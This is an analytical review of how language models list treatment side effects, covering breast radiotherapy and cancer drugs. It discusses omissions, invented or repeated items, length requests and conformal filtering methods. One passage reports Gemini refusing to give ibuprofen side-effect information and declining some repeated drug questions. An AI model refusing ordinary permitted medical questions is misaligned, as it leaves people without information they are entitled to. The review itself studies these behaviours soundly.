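*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* gives an example of such a count from another task. A model checked 213 prescriptions and marked 101 problems, 42 of which human reviewers judged to be hallucinations. They sorted the 42 into wrong dosing advice (19), drug interactions missing from the package insert (16) and false indications (7). The reviewers agreed well (kappa 0.86). A similar count for the breast lists would separate bladder effects from harmless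 or vague items.

Some of LLaMA's unsupported items, such as shoulder stiffness, are probably real side effects missing from the reference. But the consent form and patient leaflets add only a few of these, far fewer than 67.

Repetition could explain many more of the false items. When Seah and colleagues asked for 20 to 30 effects, LLaMA's precision fell to about 0.06 and its recall to 0.32, which implies a list of about 130 lines. A 1,000-token answer of that length would have fewer than 8 tokens per line, including the bullet and the line break, which is normal for a short medical phrase. LLaMA may therefore have kept writing until the software cut it off.

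Greedy decoding makes such loops more likely. Once a small model has written the same few lines twice, the most probable next line is often another copy. Yan and Jia found that models lower the scores of answers they have already given, but they studied correct lists of three items, and this mechanism may not still work after forty. A list can also run on without exact repeats if the model keeps the words "radiation-induced" and changes the organ each time, in which case the list would soon include the bladder.

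Qwen's results are clearer evidence that something other than invention is involved. In one test, it had to choose 20 to 30 effects from a list of 31 approved ones. Its average recall was 0.86 and its average precision 0.22, which implies about 98 lines for a reference of 25, far more than the 31 effects available. Copying all 31 would have given a precision of 20 ÷ 31, or 0.65, against a reference of 20, and higher against a longer one. No selection of different effects from the list could have produced both of Qwen's scores.

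There are three possible causes:

- **Repetition.** Suppose Qwen wrote out the whole menu three times, which makes 93 lines. If the matching model named each correct effect once, precision would be 25 ÷ 93, or 0.27, and recall would be 1.00. This is close to what Qwen scored.
- **Effects from outside the menu.** Qwen would have had to add about 70 of its own. Its free-form lists contained only about 16 unsupported items, so this seems less likely.
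- **Matching errors.** The matching model may have overlooked correct items, but this would have lowered recall too, and recall was high. Nor would it change the estimated length. Both scores use the same number of matches, so an error in that number cancels out.

Repetition is the most likely cause of the extra lines, but Seah and colleagues define precision over the *set* of effects a model generated, and a set contains each element only once. If their program did remove exact repeats, the extra lines must have differed in wording or come from outside the menu.

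Anyone who builds a tool has reason to care whether LLaMA's low precision comes from repeated lines or invented side effects. Suppose its 78 lines are 26 different effects written three times each, and 12 of the 26 are correct. Merging the repeats would raise its precision from 0.15 to 0.46. The lists would still be poor, but a few lines of code could remove two thirds of the text. If LLaMA had instead invented 67 side effects, removing them would take a clinician or a reliable reference.

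Seah and colleagues provide the profiles, the reference and a link to public code for generating and scoring the lists. The open models used greedy decoding, so another team should be able to reproduce their lists closely. The free-form prompt involves only 105 lists, or 210 with both versions of each profile. For each list, the team could report the number of lines, the number of different effects, the number of effects outside the chest and whether the answer reached the 1,000-token limit. Without these counts, LLaMA's precision of 0.15 describes the text it produced but does not establish that 85% of the side effects it named were false.

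### Rare and late effects

The clinicians who wrote the reference also labelled each effect by frequency and onset. The table shows the average share of early, late and less frequent effects that each model listed.

| Model | Early | Late | Rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
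| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| o4-mini | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Seah and colleagues conclude that models systematically miss rare and late effects. For late effects, this holds for the five small models but, as they note, not for o4-mini and GPT-5.3, which recalled late effects better than early ones.

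Recall also doesn't fall steadily as effects get rarer. GPT-5.3 recalled 82% of the common effects, 57% of the rare ones and 72% of the extremely rare ones. This may be partly because the groups are small. The 31 effects are divided among four frequency levels and two times of onset, which leaves about four per group, so one effect that a model always misses can lower a group's recall by a quarter.

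Two of the four prompts behind these averages showed the model a list of the approved effects, but we can still estimate a range for its recall without the list. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.79 for late effects. If it found every late effect when shown the list, its recall on the other two prompts averaged 0.58. If the list made no difference, its recall without it was also 0.79. Recall without the list should therefore lie between 0.58 and 0.79, as long as seeing the list did not make recall worse. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.14 to 0.57 for rare effects, so even in the best case GPT-5.3 missed more than four in ten of them without the list.

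For the small models, the averages probably make the free-form lists look better than they are. Under the same assumption, Gemma's recall without the menu was at most 0.29 for late effects and 0.21 for rare ones. A Gemma list used to plan follow-up would therefore omit most of the late effects.

Seah and colleagues single out one rare side effect, pericarditis, which many models missed even though two of the prompts included it in a list of options. They do not report how often each model missed it.

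### What changes when the record names the treated area

Seah and colleagues also compared the two lists that each model wrote for the same patient, one from the base profile and one from the specified profile. They calculated an overlap ratio by dividing the number of effects that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The ratio ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

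When models listed side effects freely, the ratio of effects found in both lists to all distinct effects across the two lists was 0.21 for LLaMA, 0.26 for Qwen, 0.34 for Phi, 0.44 for Mistral, 0.48 for o4-mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.3 and 0.68 for Gemma. If GPT-5.3 wrote 19 effects each time, a ratio of 0.53 means that the lists shared about 13 effects and each had about 6 that the other lacked.

Some of this change is desirable. A model told that the patient had radiotherapy to the chest wall after a mastectomy should drop breast shrinkage from its list. But the right answer can change only so much, because any two lists of 25 effects from the same 31 must share at least 19, an overlap of at least 0.61. Six of the seven models fell below this. The comparison is only approximate, because most of their lists were shorter than 25 items and contained errors.

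The reported ratios may also exaggerate the change. Seah and colleagues describe no step for matching synonyms when they compare the two lists, so "breast swelling" in one list and "swelling of the breast" in the other may have been counted as two different effects. The OpenAI models might also have given different answers to the same profile from one run to the next. Running each base profile twice would have shown how much of the difference came from chance rather than the added words.

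High overlap doesn't make a list good, because a model that wrongly listed cystitis both times would also raise its overlap score. Gemma probably scored highest because it listed only about eight effects, and the most obvious ones apply to almost any breast treatment.

### Lists of drug side effects

Studies of drug information usually find more omissions than false statements, but they define both differently from the breast study. Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, tested Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini on 20 oral cancer drugs. They asked four questions about each drug, covering precautions, storage, side effects and interactions, and asked each question three times. They compared the answers with fact sheets from a German clinic that advises patients on these drugs.

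Median completeness was 61.1% for Copilot and 73.8% for Gemini, and median accuracy was 100% for both. These figures pool all four questions, and the one about side effects also asked when to see a doctor, so they don't measure side-effect lists alone. Both chatbots gave their most complete answers about storage, where there is little to list.

Completeness in this study is close to recall, except that a false statement could count towards it. If the chatbot gave a different storage temperature from the one in the fact sheet, the researchers still counted the point as covered. Accuracy is further from precision, because the researchers rated only the statements that corresponded to something in the fact sheet, so the score cannot reveal invented effects.

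Gemini has a feature that highlights passages in its answers after comparing them with search results. In the researchers' test, it highlighted 2,147 passages. Nobody rated 977 of them (46%), because they had no counterpart in the fact sheets. Only 4 of the other 1,170 were false. Sametinger and colleagues describe the unmatched statements as partly clinically irrelevant, which is plausible because the fact sheets deliberately leave out minor effects, but some could also have been wrong.

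The reference can also be wrong for a particular country. One answer said to refrigerate trametinib, a drug for melanoma and other cancers. This matched the American label but not the European one, which specified room temperature. Side-effect sections can also differ between countries, so a scorer should use the label that applies to the patient.

The answers date from June 2024, when Copilot used GPT-4 and Gemini was version 1.5 Flash, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. One result worth retesting is that neither chatbot did noticeably worse on recently approved drugs than on commonly prescribed ones, even though less has been written about the newer drugs.

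Copilot's answers were more complete but less accurate in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2024), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, its answers about 50 common medicines had a mean completeness of 76.7% and a mean accuracy of 88.7%. For the cancer drugs, the means were 60.2% and 92.7%. The two studies used different drugs, questions and references. The earlier one checked answers against Drugs.com, which together with the Mayo Clinic's site accounted for 40.2% of Copilot's citations in the later one. If Copilot also relied on Drugs.com in the earlier study, its answers may have been more complete partly because they were checked against their own source. Copilot also searches the web before it answers, so neither study shows what the model could list from memory.

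The type of omission matters as much as the number. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications* (Abanmy, Al-Ghreimil and colleagues, 2025), four pharmacy experts and 33 trainee pharmacists rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers about three drugs. Most considered the answers correct but incomplete. For tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, the missing effects included thyroid cancer and vision problems. For the antidepressant citalopram, they included heart rhythm problems and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin.

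The prompt may partly explain the omissions. Abanmy and colleagues asked how to use the drug and what to watch out for, without mentioning side effects, so ChatGPT had to divide a short answer among doses, storage, interactions and warnings. The raters also knew which text came from ChatGPT. Still, these omissions are more serious than leaving out nausea.

*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) gives a small example of the same contrast in tone. Asked about the side effects of ibuprofen, a physician listed stomach pain, nausea and ulcers. GPT-5 began with mild stomach discomfort, nausea or dizziness and described the effects as usually temporary. Gemini declined to give information about the side effects of specific drugs. One question can't show how often such answers occur, but Gemini's refusal shows that a system can score zero recall without listing a false side effect. Sametinger and colleagues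 also found that Gemini declined to answer 9 of 240 prompts, sometimes after answering the identical question.

Models can score much better when raters grade whole answers than when they count individual effects. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions from Thailand, ChatGPT answered every question about adverse effects correctly, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini gave an incomplete answer to any question in the study. The raters scored each answer from 0 to 2. An answer that names the main effects may get full marks on such a scale, but its recall against a 25-item reference list would drop with each effect it missed.

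An audit of five chatbots in February 2025 had a much worse result. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that the researchers judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. Many of those answers were lists, because the open-ended questions usually called for several items, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. But the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the figure is too pessimistic for a neutral request such as "list the side effects of this treatment".

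### Results from newer models

No published study appears to have scored free-form side-effect lists from OpenAI's models newer than GPT-5.3 for both precision and recall. Tests on related tasks give some indication of what to expect.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to this subject. The researchers tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer behind the nose that doctors treat mainly with radiotherapy. The models worked through six stages of care, from the first examinations to follow-up, and saw only the information available at each stage. In one stage, they had to recognise side effects, propose how to manage them and decide what they meant for the rest of the treatment.

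GPT-5.6-Luna made the best decisions at this stage, scoring 83.9 out of 100. But all 30 models were worse at judging the patient's current condition at this stage than on average across the six stages. At follow-up, when late effects matter most, omissions affected 30.4% of the decisions that the clinicians' criteria required. The patients' records already described their side effects, so the test doesn't show whether a model could have listed them in advance.

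Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of the request while keeping the patient, the evidence and the scoring the same. All 30 models made worse decisions when the request was broad and open-ended than when it was focused. The free-form prompt in the breast study was more specific than a broad request because it asked for both short- and long-term effects. A doctor who types "anything I should know about her radiotherapy?" may therefore get a less complete list than the breast study's scores suggest.

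Omissions also outnumbered errors in patient education. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* compared answers from GPT-5.5 and four other models with clinical guidelines. None of the 100 answers contained harmful advice or contradicted the guidelines, but Kimi and Gemini left out more key information than the other models. GPT-5.5 scored 2.63 out of 3 for agreement with the guidelines, and Gemini scored 1.49. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* found that answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about sedation for medical procedures left out an average of 75% of the items on a safety checklist, such as the need to fast beforehand.

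Models omit items even when the input contains the complete answer, so better medical knowledge alone may not eliminate omissions. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) had models extract lists of current medicines from structured patient records. Average precision was higher than average recall for every combination of model and record format. In the breast study, precision was higher than recall for five of the seven models and equal to it for Qwen.

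Recent models also still produce false entries. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 fabricated 1,771 entries, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1,837 and Claude Opus 5 2,211, roughly three to four per prescription. Gemini fabricated fewer entries about the medicines themselves than GPT-5.6 but more in total, because it filled in more fields. These rates don't carry over to side-effect lists, because misreading handwriting is a different problem from recalling side effects. But the results show that a model can fabricate fewer of the entries that matter most and still produce more false ones overall.

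*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) examined whether models can identify when a drug is unsafe to use. It found that general texts mention a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that models show the same imbalance. Its questions were multiple choice, so it did not test what models include in a list or when they stop. The paper leaves free-form answers to future work.

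## What happens when the model is asked for a longer list

Asking for a longer list might reduce omissions. Seah and colleagues tested this by changing the free-form prompt to ask for 20–30 side effects. They chose that range to match the length of the reference lists, so a complete and correct list would usually have satisfied the request.

Precision fell for every model, by 0.09 to 0.52. Changes in recall ranged from −0.15 to +0.07. F1 also fell for every model, by 0.05 (o4-mini) to 0.22 (Qwen). The item counts in the table are estimates that assume a reference list of 25 effects.

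| Model | Items, no length requested | Items, 20–30 requested | Change in precision | Change in recall | Change in correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78 | 133 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 24 | −0.52 | +0.03 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 25 | −0.33 | −0.08 | −2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25 | 68 | −0.27 | −0.10 | −2.5 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 14 | 59 | −0.48 | +0.01 | +0.3 |
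| o4-mini | 18 | 27 | −0.20 | +0.07 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.3 | 19 | 25 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.5 |

Seah and colleagues call the changes in recall small and inconsistent, which is slightly too favorable. For LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-5.3, the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies below zero, so these models found fewer of the reference effects when asked for more items. Only o4-mini's recall clearly increased.

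The estimated lengths for Gemma, Mistral, o4-mini and GPT-5.3 all fall between 24 and 27, inside the requested range, which gives some reason to think the estimates are about right. The other three models seem to have far exceeded the range (LLaMA's lists were much too long even before the request), so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a moderately longer list.

### The yield of added items

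The yield of added items is the share of correct items among those a model adds when its list gets longer:

yield = increase in correct items ÷ increase in list length

When Gemma was asked for a longer list, its recall rose from 0.25 to 0.28 and its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.29. With 25 effects in the reference, the number of correct items rose from 6.25 to 7.0. Dividing these numbers by precision gives the length of the lists, which grew from 7.7 items (6.25 ÷ 0.81) to 24.1 (7.0 ÷ 0.29). Gemma therefore added about 16.4 items and gained 0.75 correct ones, about 5% of the number added.

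By the same calculation, o4-mini added about 9 items and got 1.75 more correct, a yield of about 19%. GPT-5.3 added about 6 items but lost half a correct item on average, so its yield is slightly negative.

Small differences in recall affect the yield, but the assumption of 25 effects does not, because the size of the reference cancels out. The confidence interval for Gemma's gain in recall is 0.00 to 0.06, which is 0 to 1.5 correct items, or 0% to 9% of those added. For o4-mini, the interval is 0.03 to 0.10, which gives a yield of roughly 8% to 28%. These ranges do not include the uncertainty in the list lengths.

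The yield is also a net figure, because the longer list is a new answer and may not contain everything in the shorter one. GPT-5.3 could have found two new effects and dropped two or three old ones. A matching error of 4% is one item in a list of 25, which is more than GPT-5.3's whole loss. Some added items may also be true effects that the reference lacks, such as shoulder stiffness or itching. A model might well list these after the obvious effects, and nobody has checked how many of the added items were of this kind.

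### The ceiling on precision

A model cannot list more correct effects than it can recall. If the request forces the list past that number, the rest must be wrong or repeated:

highest possible precision = correct effects the model can recall ÷ items it has to list

If a model can recall 15 correct effects and has to list 25 items, its precision cannot exceed 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. GPT-5.3, which listed about 15 correct effects when no length was requested, came close to this limit, with a precision of 0.58 at about 25 items. If it had stopped at 20 items, the shortest list the prompt allowed, the limit would have been 0.75.

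The reasoning behind the prompt fails because the range came from the reference. The number of effects a treatment has is a sensible target only for a model that can recall nearly all of them.

Other work supports the idea that models run out of reliable facts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They then tested three explanations:

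- **Early errors cause later ones.** They planted an error in the opening sentence and let the model continue. The later sentences were as accurate as before (91.2% of facts supported, against 90.8% without the planted error).
- **Long texts make the model less accurate.** They asked for a section on the person's career after a section of 100 to 500 words on something else. The accuracy of the career section hardly changed.
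- **The model runs out of facts it is sure of.** They compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two. Covering two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Only the last explanation fitted well, and the decline was mild. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89% of the facts in the additional 400 words were supported, compared with a yield of 5% for Gemma and 19% for o4-mini. Much of this gap is probably due to the subject, because a biographer can nearly always find another true detail, whereas breast radiotherapy has a few dozen recognised side effects.

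Length alone seems to cause little difficulty. In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's general-knowledge test, where correct answers had three to eight items, models typically scored only 1 to 3 points lower when the answer had four or more items than when it had three. No question required more items than existed.

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open models 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and medical case reports, and asked for every item of a certain kind, with and without a minimum number of items. When a document contained fewer items than the minimum, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% without the minimum to 55.4% with it. The minimum did not raise this share when the document already contained enough items.

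Most of the items models added to reach the requested number were real text from the source that didn't answer the question. One model, asked to list at least three requests from an email that contained only one, added the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Including cystitis in a list of side effects of breast radiotherapy is a similar error, because it is a real side effect of radiotherapy to another part of the body.

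Softer wording helped only partly. Telling the models to list whatever was available if there were fewer items removed the padding on average, but the models then missed more true items. Even asking for "up to" a number of items raised the share of overlong lists to 42.7%. All of these lists came from a document given to the model, so the percentages may not apply to lists from memory. Barali and Paudel cite an experiment on lists from memory, in which Ivgi and colleagues asked for 25 facts where at most 10 existed. The answers went from correct facts to invented ones and then to repetitions.

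### Differences between models and the curve for one model

A precision-recall curve describes a single model. Scores from different models don't form such a curve, because models differ both in how much they have learned about side effects and in how likely they are to list a doubtful one.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) asked six models for long answers to three sets of questions, then divided the number of claims in the answers by the number of reference facts. They conclude that the trade-off appears only in overlong answers, chiefly those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

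The clearest case is LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics with an average of 7.4 reference facts each. GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact, with 38.6% precision and 42.6% recall. Gemini made 8.1, with 28.6% precision and 44.4% recall. On average, Gemini's answers therefore contained about 21 more claims, of which the evidence supported roughly 2, and covered about 0.1 more reference facts.

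The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On biographies, Gemini had both the highest precision and the highest recall. On a third set of mixed questions, it made the most claims per fact but had slightly lower recall than the larger LLaMA model. Precision was low throughout because a claim counted as supported only if it appeared in the retrieved documents, and many of the unsupported claims may have been true.

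In the breast study, the same ratio was 0.3 for Gemma and about 0.75 for the OpenAI models when the prompt set no length. At 20–30 items, it was close to 1 for all three, far below Gemini's 8.1, but precision had already dropped sharply. A list can therefore be too long for a model to fill accurately even when it is no longer than the reference.

Jafari and colleagues also weighted the reference facts by importance, using a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it was to the topic. The tested models covered the few most important facts better than the full set, so the facts a longer answer might add tend to be ones rated less important. But a side effect can be severe without being central to the topic, as with pericarditis in an account of breast radiotherapy, where fatigue is more prominent.

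### How to trace the curve

Seah and colleagues' two free-form prompts give two points for each model. A proper curve needs a score for every item, so that the evaluator can move a cut-off through one ranking. The simplest score is how often an item recurs:

1. Run the same prompt many times, with software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding will not work here.
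2. Merge different wordings of the same effect across all the lists.
3. Calculate the share of lists that contain each effect, and rank the effects by it.
4. Keep the effects above a cut-off, calculate precision and recall, then lower the cut-off and repeat.

Suppose a model writes 20 lists for one patient, and the reference has 10 effects. The numbers are invented.

| Effect | Lists that contain it | In the reference? |
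|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 20 | Yes |
| Radiation dermatitis | 20 | Yes |
| Breast swelling | 18 | Yes |
| Lymphoedema | 17 | Yes |
| Breast pain | 15 | Yes |
| Cystitis | 14 | No |
| Pneumonitis | 11 | Yes |
| Rib fracture | 7 | Yes |
| Diarrhoea | 5 | No |
| Pericarditis | 4 | Yes |
| Hair loss on the head | 3 | No |
| Blood in the urine | 2 | No |

The other two reference effects, hypothyroidism and brachial plexopathy, never appear. Moving the cut-off gives four points on the curve:

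| Keep effects in at least | Items | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 lists | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 lists | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 5 lists | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2 lists | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

As the list gets longer, the yield falls from one correct item in two to one in three. Recall stops at 0.80 because the model never listed some of the effects, and no cut-off can recover them. F1 is highest with a cut-off of 5 lists, but that cut-off leaves out pericarditis, so the best cut-off depends on the harm each error can do.

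Twenty lists give only a rough ranking. If the model includes an effect half the time, its measured frequency has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and an effect included 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing. An evaluator should also choose the cut-off on one group of patients and test it on another, because it may fit these 20 lists partly by luck.

Stated confidence, where the evaluator asks the model how likely each item is to be correct, takes less computation than recurrence. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to ask. Numerical ratings worked better than true-or-false answers, and combining several ratings of the same claim helped further. Asking the model to reason first did not reliably help, and larger models did not consistently rate claims better.

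Confidence scores that work on one subject may also fail on another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a version of the model Qwen3-14B to decide which of its short answers to release. On trivia questions like those used in training, it released more answers than a simpler confidence filter (30.9% against 20.2%) with fewer errors (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second set of questions, it beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answered. A cut-off tuned on drug side effects would need a separate test on radiotherapy side effects.

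### When recurrence misleads

Recurrence is a good guide when errors are random, because a random mistake rarely appears in many lists. But a model can also make the same mistake nearly every time. In the example, cystitis appears in 14 of the 20 lists and pneumonitis in 11, so any cut-off that removes cystitis also removes pneumonitis.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in short factual answers. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples were all wrong in the same way. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

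A method that relies on agreement among samples cannot find self-consistent errors, which the model repeats from sample to sample. Tan and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance. On science questions answered by LLaMA-3.1-8B, a method of this kind scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

A second model may help. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error on a question, LLaMA-3.1-70B repeated it too only 9.6% of the time. Suppose another model also writes 20 lists for the patient in the example, 2 with cystitis and 13 with pneumonitis. Cystitis is then in 16 of the 40 combined lists and pneumonitis in 24, so a cut-off at half the lists now excludes cystitis and keeps pneumonitis.

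The 9.6% may be too optimistic for side effects, though, since several models in the breast study listed cystitis. If they share this error because texts about radiotherapy often mention the bladder, adding more models would only make cystitis look more certain.

### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

An evaluator who picks a cut-off by eye cannot promise how it will perform on the next patient. Conformal methods can, under certain conditions. They use a calibration set, which is a group of earlier answers that experts have already checked. Chen and colleagues describe the standard version, which for side-effect lists would work like this:

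1. Score every item in every calibration list, for example by recurrence.
2. In each list, find the highest score of any false item. A cut-off there removes every false item from that list.
3. Arrange these cut-offs from lowest to highest. For a 90% target and *n* lists, multiply *n* + 1 by 0.90, round up, and take the cut-off at that position.
4. In each new list, keep only the items that score above it.

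A new list then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false items, provided the new patients and lists resemble those in the calibration set.

With 21 patients, as in the breast study, a 90% target uses the 20th of the 21 cut-offs. A 95% target uses the highest, so a single confident error in one patient's list would determine the cut-off for everyone. A 96% target is impossible with so few patients, unless the tool shows no items.

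When the model repeats an error across lists, the method has to remove more items. If cystitis appeared in 14 of 20 lists for more than a tenth of the patients, a 90% target would need a cut-off at least that high, which in the worked example would remove pneumonitis, rib fracture and pericarditis. Longer lists also require more certainty about each item. If each of 19 items independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are is only 38%. Raising that to 90% requires each item to have about a 99.4% chance of being correct.

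Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, tested three versions on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with long answers. One answer compares the side effects of amitriptyline and alprazolam, and wrongly states that confusion is not typical of them. The older versions set the cut-off by the most confident false claim in each answer. Noh and colleagues instead had three models rate each claim and multiplied the ratings, starting from the highest, until the product became too small. They also set separate cut-offs for different kinds of question. All three versions met their targets on average, but they kept very different shares of the claims:

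| Version | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for every answer | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Cut-off that varies with the question | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Noh and colleagues' version | 71% | 50% | 30% |

Filtering only removes items, so it can lower recall but not raise it. If a filter kept half of the correct effects in GPT-5.3's free-form lists, recall would drop from 0.60 to 0.30, or from 15 of 25 effects to between 7 and 8. If it kept 30%, recall would be 0.18. This is only an illustration, because the MedLFQA answers came mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the percentages cover false claims as well as true ones.

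A weaker guarantee suits lists better. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) limit the average share of kept claims that are false (one minus precision). A tool could then aim for an average precision of 0.90 instead of requiring nine lists in ten to contain no false items.

The mathematics is harder because a stricter cut-off does not always improve precision. In the worked example, keeping effects that appear in at least 11 lists gives one false item in seven. Raising the cut-off to 14 removes pneumonitis, a true item, but keeps cystitis, the false one, so one item in six is now false. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the strictest cut-off and relax it only while the estimated share of false claims stays within the limit. On MedLFQA, their method stayed within the limit and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.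 The guarantee holds on average over patients, not for any particular patient. It also allows the share of false claims to exceed the limit slightly if replacing one calibration example would move the cut-off.

Blank answers can make a filter look better than it is, because an empty list contains no false items and so counts as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Luna on general questions with a 95% target. After filtering, only 17.23% of the answers still contained anything, and 89.14% of those were fully supported. Counting blanks as successes gives a success rate of about 98%, with blanks contributing 83 percentage points.

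*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found heavy losses on questions that need facts from several documents. Across two older models and three sets of questions, filters with a 90% target kept 20% to 60% of the claims, and those with a 95% target kept 4% to 31%. Anyone comparing such filters for side-effect lists should therefore ask for recall and the share of blank lists as well as the success rate.

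The guarantee also weakens when new cases differ from the calibration set. Noh and colleagues calibrated their method on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. They aimed for 80% of answers to be free of false claims, but only 65% to 77% were, depending on the group. Reweighting the calibration set to resemble the new questions brought two of the three groups closer to the target. Chen and colleagues found similar failures when the calibration answers came from a different model. A hospital that changes its model, or extends a breast radiotherapy tool to pelvic treatment, would have to collect new expert-checked lists and set the cut-off again.

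## Why some models list too much and others too little

A side-effect list depends on how reliably the model ranks true effects above false ones and on when it stops. The ranking determines the precision-recall curve, and the stopping point determines where on the curve the list falls. If a model ranks effects well but stops early, it omits effects it could have listed. A long list from a model that ranks them poorly contains many false items.

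No published study appears to have traced the cause of the errors in the breast study. Seah and colleagues described the balance between precision and recall but did not test what causes it, so any explanation of their results is an inference from other work.

When asked for 20–30 side effects, four of the models wrote lists of roughly the same length, an estimated 24 to 27 items. Gemma listed about 7 correct effects, Mistral 7 or 8, GPT-5.3 14 or 15 and o4-mini 16. Because the lists were similar in length, most of this twofold gap probably comes from differences in knowledge rather than from some models stopping sooner.

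Gemma's ordinary lists had only about eight items, but that was about the right place to stop given what it could recall. When asked for longer lists, it added another 16 items but less than one more correct effect. The comparison is imperfect because asking for a certain length may change more than the length. Mistral's longer lists, for example, had about two fewer correct effects than its ordinary ones.

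### What the models know

ListQA, a general-knowledge test by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, measures how well models recall complete lists. Its 9,045 questions come from Wikipedia tables on subjects such as sport, films and politics. One question is which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024. The main score is F1, with one-to-one matching between the model's items and the correct ones.

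Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 36.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 35.0%, and more than half of the models scored below 20%. Newer models may do better. Extended reasoning helped every model tested with it, but it helped more on simple lists than on lists that also required details of each item.

The researchers then gave some of the models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points:

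| Model | From memory | With the source page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | 37.6% |

Gemma 4 31B scored well below GPT-5.4 mini when working from memory but above it when given the page, so it could evidently write a good list once it had the facts. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that recalling the facts is the main bottleneck, although the smallest models also had trouble extracting answers from the page.

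The source page may also help models stop, because a table shows both what belongs in the answer and where it ends. But stopping seems to matter less in this test, since scores depended only slightly on how many items the correct answer had, and models that wrote more were not more accurate.

A model can list the right number of items and still make errors of knowledge. In one of the paper's worked examples, a model was asked which films won a South African film award between 2017 and 2022. There were four winners, and the model listed four films. Three were correct, but the fourth, *Wonderlus*, had only been nominated, and the model left out *Kanarie*, which had won.

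ListQA's low scores shouldn't be applied directly to side effects, because many of its questions are obscure, while hospitals and charities describe the side effects of breast radiotherapy in many leaflets. The test shows that missing knowledge can cause both false items and omissions, but not how much knowledge of these side effects the models in the breast study lacked.

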